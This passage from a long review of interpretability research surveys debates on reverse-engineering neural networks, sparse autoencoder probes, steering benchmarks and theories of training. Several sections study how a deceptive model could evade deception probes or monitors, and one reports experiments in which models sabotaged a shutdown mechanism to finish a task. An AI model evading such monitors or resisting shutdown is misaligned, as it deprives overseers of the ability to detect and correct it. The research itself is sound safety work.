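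Superposition makes the first step very hard, and it worried Olah more than the size of the models. If features overlap, a rarely active one could lie along almost any direction, and researchers have no obvious way to know that they have found them all. Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) illustrates how many may be missing. Anthropic had found 13 million features in Claude using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features stood for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or over a billion. He called the missing ones "dark matter" and thought that, without a breakthrough,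 the rarest might be impossible to find. A plan that a model acts on only in strange circumstances would probably be among the rarest.

Olah's main hope is that features come in families. Some language models have neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. With 50,000 tokens and 20 languages, that one pattern could describe up to a million features. This would make them easier to understand, in the same way that a database with millions of rows is easy to understand if every row has the same columns. Someone would still have to check for features that break the pattern, and those are the ones a safety auditor cares about. AI systems could do some of this checking, but Olah would rather people did it, because an AI auditor may not be trustworthy. He calls the plan highly speculative and thinks it has a significant chance of failing.

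### What "complete" could mean

Gao admits to having no watertight definition of full understanding. The commenter who raised debugging goes through three possible definitions and objects to each.

On the most literal reading of complete reverse-engineering, one person could answer any question about the network without delegating to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI systems take in much of that detail, and nobody could hold it all in their head. This seems right. Reading through a list of a billion features at one per second would take more than 30 years. The best answer to this objection is that nobody understands the Linux kernel in this sense either, yet people can find out how any part of it works.

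That answer leads to a looser definition, on which a person can answer any single question given enough time, looking up only the relevant details. The commenter objects that a perfect answer to even one question requires all the detail, since the person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Someone does have to check everything, but one person doesn't have to hold it all in mind at once. Many people could check the network part by part and record their results, as they might with a very long proof. Computers could help too. Olah mentions the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, which computers proved in a way people can't follow. A check like that might rule out a behaviour without giving anybody much understanding. It could also be enormous, because a million parts have about 500 billion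 pairs that might interact.

Under the weakest definition, a person would support each answer with good but fallible arguments rather than proof, and hope to be much more reliable than someone using simpler methods. The commenter was more optimistic about this before networks turned out to repair themselves after ablations and to contain "negative heads", attention heads that work against the answer the rest of the network favours. Both make it easy to misjudge what a component contributes. The commenter also wonders why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious. One answer is that researchers aiming at completeness have to keep going as long as anything remains unexplained, whereas those with a practical task can stop when their method works. Even so, fallible arguments can only support the claim that a model is very unlikely to lie, which is less than Olah wanted.

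The commenter likes most of the research done under this name and mainly objects to describing it by a goal that is probably impossible. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is less willing to lower the goal. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

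### Measuring progress without a definition

All of these definitions assume that there is an explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations people can extract. They argue that, if so, it makes sense to ask how well a proposed explanation fits the network. Gao suggests two ways to measure this fit.

One way to measure how much of a layer has been explained is to test descriptions of its features. A researcher writes a short description of when each feature activates, such as "on the names of Texan cities". A person or a model that sees only the descriptions then predicts the activations on new text. The researcher replaces the real activations with these predictions and measures how much worse the network performs. Suppose the network's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 5.0 if the researcher deletes the layer's output,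 and is 3.4 with the predicted activations. The descriptions then preserve (5.0 − 3.4) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 80%, of what the layer contributes.

Researchers can also test circuits. If they think a few components produce a behaviour, they can neutralise the others by fixing their activations at their average values. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour remains, and it is also necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. It therefore tests the proposed role of each component as well as the choice of components.

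An average over all kinds of training text makes for a harder test than an average over the test prompts. If every test prompt describes one person giving something to another, an average over those prompts still contains the information that something is changing hands. Gao's team used the harder test and found circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the single numbers that a head handles). A well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and the researchers didn't try to explain the MLPs. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because Gao's team trained special networks with very few connections, while the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one.

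Gao also admits that the strictest measures researchers can think of give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". For now, researchers have to use weaker measures and make progress by doing well on gradually stricter ones. Gao worries that few people will want to do this, since a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more.

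Gao compares the situation to research on AI capabilities, which has advanced very quickly even though nobody has a precise definition of artificial general intelligence. A sceptic could reply that capabilities researchers did not start with scores of zero on the tests they cared about most. Scores of zero are weak evidence either way, because a very strict test may give the same score to a method that almost works and one that is hopeless.

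An explanation could score highly and still omit the rarest cases, which are the ones Olah's aim concerns, because both kinds of test average over a lot of text. Suppose a model lies in only one circumstance, which arises on one token in a billion, and an explanation leaves this out. Even if the omission raised the loss on that token by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.00000001.

### When training works against the measurement

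Another commenter on Gao's essay argues that partial understanding helps only up to a point. Many practical safety methods measure a signal inside the network, such as the output of a probe for deception, and then train the network to reduce it. But this training can lower the signal without removing the deception.

For example, suppose a toy network has two activations, which are (2, 0) when it is deceiving the user. A later layer uses the first activation to produce the deceptive answer, and a probe reads the same activation to detect deception. If the developers add the probe's output to the loss, gradient descent might remove the deception, but it might instead change the parameters so that the activations become (0, 2) and the later layer uses the second one. The probe would then read 0, and the network would deceive users exactly as before.

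Hubinger calls a tool robust to training if it keeps giving correct answers even when developers train on its output. If such a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this, the model really has stopped caring about them. In 2022 he judged that there had been essentially no progress towards such tools. Developers can instead use a tool's output only to choose between training methods, not as part of the loss. According to one commenter, this makes models learn more slowly to hide things from the tool, but doesn't remove the incentive to hide them.

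In the toy network, anyone who understood both activations and the weights that read them would notice the change. The commenter therefore expects complete understanding to have much greater potential, but claims only that it may be more robust. Developers who understood the network could also find and correct the cause of its deception, so they would have less need to train on the signal.

Reverse-engineering a network completely doesn't fully solve this problem, because people would do it with tools, and training can exploit flaws in those tools too. Hubinger suggests understanding the changes gradient descent makes as it makes them. Someone who knows why a parameter changed can tell whether the network became easier to interpret or only started to fool the tool. This requires understanding the network throughout training, which takes much more than explaining the finished model.

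Hubinger thinks a model trying to avoid detection would be a tougher opponent than gradient descent. It could decide to think about deception very rarely, or to behave well until something very strange happens, without needing to know how its thoughts appear in its activations. A complete account would include that policy, but the researchers compiling it would be working against a capable adversary. Hubinger would rather find something a model needs before it can deceive, such as the ability to plan far ahead, and prevent that from developing. This works only if there is no other route to deception.

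Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but defends the attempt as risky work that would be very valuable if it succeeded. The commenter who argued that partial understanding can only help so much thinks the attempt could succeed in time if advanced AI is more than a few years away and AI systems can do much of the work. That commenter considers a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort. Researchers who expect to need answers sooner have a reason to look for something they can use now.

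## The case for smaller goals tied to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue complete reverse-engineering too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team gave up that goal and urges more researchers to take the same approach. The team now chooses problems that could affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well for people, an approach that supporters call pragmatic interpretability.

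Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he entered the field thinking researchers might come to understand everything important in these models, though he saw a good chance of failure. He still thinks it was worth trying. He used to see a low chance that the field would be "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. He no longer expects interpretability to rule out deception, as Olah hoped, and he doubts that anything else can. He compares ruling it out to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

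### Why the team changed course

A Google DeepMind team was disappointed by progress toward fully reverse-engineering networks, including its own. Sparse autoencoders never reproduce a network's activations exactly, and the error shows no sign of going away. Features can overlap across layers as well as within them. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, and this self-repair makes the results hard to interpret. Researchers can train networks that are easier to understand, but the team sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for leading models. Those models also increasingly write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools before they answer, so explaining one answer can mean explaining thousands of passes through the network.

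The team guesses that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have succeeded with some of the legible structure but have made little progress on the rest. If the guess is right, the last few per cent of a network will be the hardest to explain, and Hubinger feared that this part might contain a plan to deceive.

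More capable models also gave the team new things to study. Before 2025, researchers had seen only minor signs that models could tell when someone was testing them, so they could hardly study how to prevent it. Anthropic later reduced this awareness in one of its models by subtracting a direction computed from a single pair of prompts. Nanda was struck that this worked and that years of research aimed at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it.

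The team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several. It does not say that the work is useless or should stop, and it can't rule out success with more time and investment. But it thinks the next person to join the field would probably do more good by working on practical tasks. A more contentious claim is that people should also judge ambitious work by what it lets them do on a task, not by how closely it reconstructs a network's activations. Gao, who wants the field to adopt ever stricter measures of faithfulness, would presumably disagree.

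The case for smaller goals depends partly on when people need results. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It especially values work that pays off within two to five years, because it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive by then. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want frequent feedback, because it thinks research without clear milestones makes less progress for the same effort.

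### From a goal to a task

Nobody can yet test a method on the AI systems that most worry the team, so it uses proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal. A typical project has four steps:

1. Choose a goal that would matter for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. The team calls this a North Star.
2. Find a proxy task for it. For this goal, the task could be to take a current model that behaves differently in tests and suppress the difference. A good proxy task is one where success would convince the researcher that the goal had come closer.
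3. Try the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, steering, and starting the model's answer for it with words like "My secret plan is". Develop something new only if these fail.
4. Keep looking for ways in which the task and the goal could come apart, and change the task if they do.

Training data can contain misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. One project the team supervised aimed to control what a model learns from such data. For the proxy task, the researchers put a cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. This is difficult because the data has no examples of what to do when the cue is absent. After several methods failed, the researchers found that ablating the directions for unwanted concepts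 during training worked.

Researchers can also start from curiosity and look for a proxy task afterwards. Two researchers compared a reasoning model, trained to work through problems in writing, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could backtrack fairly well. They guessed that the extra training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

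The team limits the time spent on such exploration. It aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working, and recommends trying something else if no proxy task has been found by then. Anyone who wants to continue should set a new limit and extend only once.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

The team arrived at this procedure largely through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of that year, it tried to reconstruct activations more accurately from a given number of features. Nanda says he didn't learn much from this. The error shrank, but nobody knew how small it had to be before the method became useful.

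In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features to avoid those patterns and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

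They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful. For example, the model might be asked just to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The ordinary probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did very well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

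Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some information that the probe needed. That may not be the whole explanation. If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few features, even a perfect autoencoder would do badly on this task.

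The sparse autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their training prompts. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws with simpler methods too. They also compared probes on many datasets, and according to Smith and colleagues, those using sparse autoencoders did better only rarely, mainly when many of the labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that these probes "do not consistently beat baselines", even in difficult conditions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully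 independent. Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse.

The ordinary probe's near-perfect score also warrants some caution. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people have had little chance to try to defeat such probes, whereas they have spent years inventing jailbreaks. He is still enthusiastic, because a probe takes so little compute that it can run every time someone uses a model.

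### AxBench and the trouble with labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford group that includes Potts, compared sparse autoencoders with prompting, fine-tuning (further training) and several other methods for steering two sizes of Gemma 2. It used 500 concepts per layer, for two layers in each model.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answer. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three:

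score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent answer that is all about the bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0. This matters because steering too strongly can easily ruin an answer. For each concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

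Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. A separate test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text, including texts that used a related word in a different sense. One of the simplest methods was among the best at this. It averages the activations on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test. They can learn without labels, while most of the other methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, but this saved very little money because another language model wrote those examples for less than a cent per concept.

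In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* challenged the steering result. Steering with a sparse autoencoder requires picking a feature for the concept, and AxBench relied on existing labels to do this. Such labels usually describe the text on which a feature activates, but increasing the feature may have a different effect. With a different way of choosing labels, sparse autoencoders performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. AxBench had reported much worse results because of the labels it used, though sparse autoencoders probably still perform worse than prompting.

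By then Google DeepMind had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues had said that no single negative result changed their views much, but that if sparse autoencoders were a real breakthrough, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They also acknowledged that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset of examples instead.

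### A model that resisted being shut down

A companion post by Google DeepMind proposes investigating harmful actions to find out why a model took them. A model that sabotages a safety system might be pursuing its own ends, or it might have misunderstood its instructions, and the right response depends on which. The team tried this on a case from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade had found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so they can finish a set of maths problems. Many people would suspect that these models have an instinct for self-preservation.

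Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep running a command to get the next problem, then submit all its answers at the end. When it ran the command to get the third problem, it also received a warning that running the command again would shut it down, which would prevent it from ever submitting its answers. The researchers counted anything other than running the command immediately as non-compliance, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

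The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. Every time the model failed to allow a shutdown, even when the instructions had told it in advance to do so, it wrote that it needed to finish the main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the instructions to finish the task and to allow a shutdown conflicted, and that it wasn't clear which took priority. So the researchers changed the instructions and ran 1,000 trials of each version.

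| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 trials each. The researchers never looked at any model's activations. Written reasoning can be misleading, but here they used it to form a guess, tested the guess by changing a sentence, and got the result they predicted. The team no longer thinks that methods using a network's internals are inherently more rigorous. It accepts that work like this is not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense.

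Palisade's post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, however, reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own experiment, it worked less well than theirs. Palisade's 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and again finds that the wording of the prompt matters. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

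A commenter on the Google DeepMind study objected that it explains away the behavior people should worry about. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a capable model may do it without any survival instinct, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One reply drew a distinction between a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and a model that has a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment gives good reason to think Gemini resisted because of its task, and it isn't evidence of a general tendency. But resisting shutdown to finish a task could still be dangerous in a model with a more consequential task and less careful instructions, and the researchers describe the results as a sign of accident risk.

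### Whether anyone can plan a discovery

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that people make important discoveries by asking which work will have the most impact. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work.

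Ngo and Shah turned out to disagree less about curiosity than about risk. Ngo wants research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance whether a safety method will work. He thinks less principled methods may help, but only with luck, and can also do harm. Shah agrees that any of them might backfire, but expects them to reduce risk substantially on the whole. Someone who shares Ngo's view of such methods has little reason to follow the team's advice, however well it works on proxy tasks.

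The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team argues that the field probably has more than enough already, because researchers enjoy such work so much. It admits that it finds it hard to judge how many people do each kind of research.

Some of the work the team most admires fits Ngo's picture fairly well. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the work on test awareness, prefers to explore freely, with objective tasks only as a final check. In one project with Lindsey, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They might have given up under a strict two-week limit. The team replies that most researchers shouldn't copy Lindsey's group, because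 it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover.

### What a score can miss

Judging research by task scores could also discourage work that improves understanding. Methods that use a network's internals take more effort than writing a prompt, but they would be compared with prompts on the same task. A project that taught people a lot about a network but scored no better than a well-written prompt would look like a failure, and researchers might eventually stop taking on such projects.

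Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. They can also use an explanation to make a prediction that might turn out wrong. For instance, if a model refuses harmful requests because of a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply. The team asks for predictions about behaviour because a claim like "this feature is causally meaningful" is too easy to confirm.

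This works well for explanations of a particular behaviour. It is less useful for a project like explaining every feature in a layer, which might not allow any new predictions about behaviour until it is nearly finished. For such projects, Gao proposes measuring faithfulness directly. The team's experience in 2024 is a reason to be wary of that, because a faithfulness score rose for months without anyone learning from it whether the method was useful.

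A proxy task has the opposite weakness, because people can get better at it without getting closer to the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, identifies this as the main risk. The team's own example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could get a perfect score on a test but miss every carefully planned deception. The team recommends deliberately looking for such failures and testing methods on new kinds of data. These precautions can reveal failures on today's models, but nobody can run them on models that don't exist yet.

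Another commenter gave an example of the difficulty: the trick of starting a model's answer for it. This works well for extracting secrets from current models, but perhaps only because they don't recognize it. The commenter suggested building test models that do recognize the trick, since they would resemble future systems more closely. Someone replying from the team's side supported building models to test one specific prediction like this, but expected that exploring artificial models more generally would turn up quirks that real models don't share.

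## The case for explaining networks at another level

Gao and Google DeepMind's team disagree about how much of a network researchers need to explain. Other critics think individual components are the wrong place to start, however much of the network researchers want to explain. Some would study patterns across the whole network, and others would study the training that produced it.

### Starting from the whole network

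Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a large network is a complex system. It has huge numbers of components with countless weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that no small group of its parts has. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists add up what each neuron contributes to a thought. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same. They say it is only an assumption that networks reason in steps people could understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise call it a conjecture.

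Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people can't explain many of their own decisions. A driver often has no idea why she chose one parking space over the next, because many small influences affected the choice. This is good evidence that a complex system may be unable to report its reasons, but weaker evidence that nobody else could find them, because researchers can read every activation in a network, while the driver can't read her own neurons.

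Their other evidence is the field's track record, which they consider very poor. In 2021 researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a convincing pattern, but it disappeared on a different dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The article, published in AI Frontiers, also criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Some of these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. But saliency maps don't describe mechanisms, so their failure isn't evidence against studying mechanisms. A fairer complaint is that the field's successes are narrow. *Can Mechanistic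 Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units. A simple version subtracts averages, as one method in AxBench did. A researcher averages a model's activations when it follows instructions to be honest, then subtracts the average when it follows instructions to lie. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction for honesty would be (2, 0). The researcher can use this direction to steer the model, or monitor new answers by measuring how far their activations lie along it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that methods of this general kind have made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and have removed knowledge with dangerous uses.

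Anthropic's work on test awareness supports this approach, because the researchers didn't need to know which circuits produced the direction they subtracted. But the approach has the weakness Olah illustrated with dog heads. Someone who starts from the concept of honesty will probably find a direction that separates honest answers from lies, but that direction may track something that accompanies honesty, such as a confident tone. To find out, the researcher has to test what else activates the direction and what later components do with it.

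Researchers who study mechanisms reply that they don't have to start from the smallest parts. They too look for features as directions across many neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge of reductionism because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. In an account of a brain circuit, a neuron's firing is a single step, but it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that medicine, physics and neuroscience already use mechanistic explanations for systems with emergent behaviour.

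This seems a good answer to the general objection about complex systems, though it has a drawback. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene. This standard is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Gao's.

### Whether a short explanation must leave things out

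Hendrycks and Hiscott's most general argument is that a short explanation can't capture everything a large model does. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. They think people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a kilobyte could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation must therefore omit the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

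Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Let f be the network and let g be an explanation that predicts the network's output for every input. Then:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x)

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer than the one for g.

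The theorem rules out less than it seems to. A single wrong prediction among 10⁴⁷ possible prompts would satisfy it, and it doesn't identify the prompt. It also concerns the length of the shortest possible program, not the size of the parameter file. A terabyte of parameters might be equivalent to a much shorter program, and no general method can calculate how short.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a better reason to expect that no equivalent of a network is short enough to grasp. They say that three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out rules that matter a great deal. Recognising everyday objects is similarly hard to condense. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that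 clowns often hold them and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so any system that uses them has to store them.

The same argument weakens the comparison with the weather. Lillicrap and Kording note that a few numbers such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of the animal's whole life. A network's parameters seem more like brain cells than atoms, since different ones store different facts.

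All this makes a one-paragraph explanation of a language model very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a long explanation that people consult a little at a time. Nobody could summarise a telephone directory in a paragraph without losing nearly all the numbers, but anyone can look up a number in it. Such an explanation wouldn't imply that the model was needlessly large, because the full explanation could be as long as the network.

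*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method that tries to minimise the length of the description needed for each input. Suppose a network has 10,000 parts and each takes 1,000 bits to describe, so the full description takes 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. If the network uses only 20 parts on a given input, it takes about 270 bits to identify them and 20,000 bits to describe them, a total of about 2.5 kilobytes. A part need not be a neuron or a layer. The knowledge that the sky is blue might be spread over several layers and still count as one part, if removing it changes the output only when the network uses that fact.

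Braun and colleagues tested their method only on toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor of that method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each parameter matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, and found that a small fraction of these could account for the model's behaviour on any one input. A reader can ignore the rest only if removing them, in any combination, doesn't change the output. So the training procedure searches for the removals that would damage the output most, and adjusts the simple matrices until those removals no longer damage it.

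This partly answers the compression argument, but on a network thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. It depends on Bushnaq and colleagues' assumption that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about countless weak connections, each answer might depend slightly on almost every mechanism, and a list of the mechanisms behind it would be little use.

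The compression argument also counts against representation engineering. A direction for honesty may consist of only a few thousand numbers, so it must leave out most of the network's information about honesty and lies. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that they mainly want to control models, and that this doesn't require a full explanation. But a monitor that misses unusual cases will fail in the situations they consider most dangerous.

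### Explaining the training instead

Because a trained network takes so long to describe, Lillicrap and Kording suggest explaining how it learns instead of what it contains afterwards. The code that defines a network capable of learning to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and students can understand it. The training method is also more useful than the finished parameters to someone who wants to build a variant. However, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a 2020 review, notes that the description must also include the training data, which is far from compact.

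Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the study of training is becoming a science, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict overall properties of a network from its architecture, data, objective and learning rule. They want the theory to leave out some details, because a description that included every detail would be as large as the network itself.

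One regularity they describe applies to the two-parameter network that learned to multiply by 1.5. If gradient descent takes very small steps, w₂² − w₁² stays the same throughout training, because each parameter changes at a rate proportional to the other and their squares therefore grow equally fast. At the start, w₂² − w₁² = 1² − 0.5² = 0.75. Training ends when w₁ × w₂ = 1.5. Only one pair of positive numbers meets both conditions, roughly 1.08 and 1.39. The parameters settled near 1.09 and 1.38, slightly off because the steps were not infinitely small. Someone who knew the starting values could have predicted the result. Larger networks have similar conserved quantities, though far too few to determine every parameter.

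Another result, which applies to realistic networks, concerns sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For a single parameter w, suppose the loss is ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The slope is sw, so a training step of size η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, w overshoots zero by more at every step. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. Each step multiplies w by −0.5 at a sharpness of 150, so w settles toward zero, and by −1.5 at a sharpness of 250, so w swings ever more widely.

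When researchers trained three kinds of image classifier on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, the limit for step size η, and stayed there. Training did not break down. Researchers later explained that the parameters swing back and forth at this limit, which pushes them towards flatter parts of the loss surface. Someone who knows the step size can therefore predict the sharpness a typical network will reach, and that halving the step size will double it.

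The prediction is the same whether a network has learned to recognise cats or lorries, so it doesn't identify which algorithm the network runs. Theory comes somewhat closer to describing what a network learns when the network is linear. Under suitable starting conditions, linear networks learn the strongest statistical patterns in their data first, and researchers can solve equations to find when the network learns each pattern.

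Other researchers study how particular circuits form. Barez and colleagues list this approach, called developmental interpretability, as one of six orientations in the field. Common subjects include induction heads and modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A small network's circuit for modular addition forms gradually, although the network's test results improve suddenly.

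### Where the approaches need each other

Simon and colleagues see learning mechanics as a complement to mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and add a psychology of models that would study their capabilities, personality and goals. Researchers can't work out what a circuit means from mathematics alone, because nobody can write down a formula for telling cats from dogs using a photograph's pixels. Theorists therefore need other researchers to find structures worth explaining. For example, the discovery of induction heads has already led to mathematical work on how they form.

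Researchers who study mechanisms also need an account of training, since they can describe a circuit without knowing why training produced it. Simon and colleagues compare this to studying biology without evolution. An account of training could show whether a circuit is an accident of one run or something similar networks will also learn, and so whether an explanation is likely to apply to the next model.

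A theory of training could also help settle the dispute over compression. Simon and colleagues list several assumptions that mechanistic researchers make, including that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs. People can look up an explanation part by part only if this assumption holds. If theorists could work out when gradient descent produces such networks and when it spreads every computation across the whole network, researchers would know in advance which networks are worth reverse-engineering. For now they have to try it to find out, and they have made the most progress with very small networks.

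## Can a small network be understood completely

The small network researchers have explained most thoroughly does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. It has one task, and people already know how to do it. If researchers can't completely explain even a network like this, they have little reason to expect success with a language model.

### A network that learned to add

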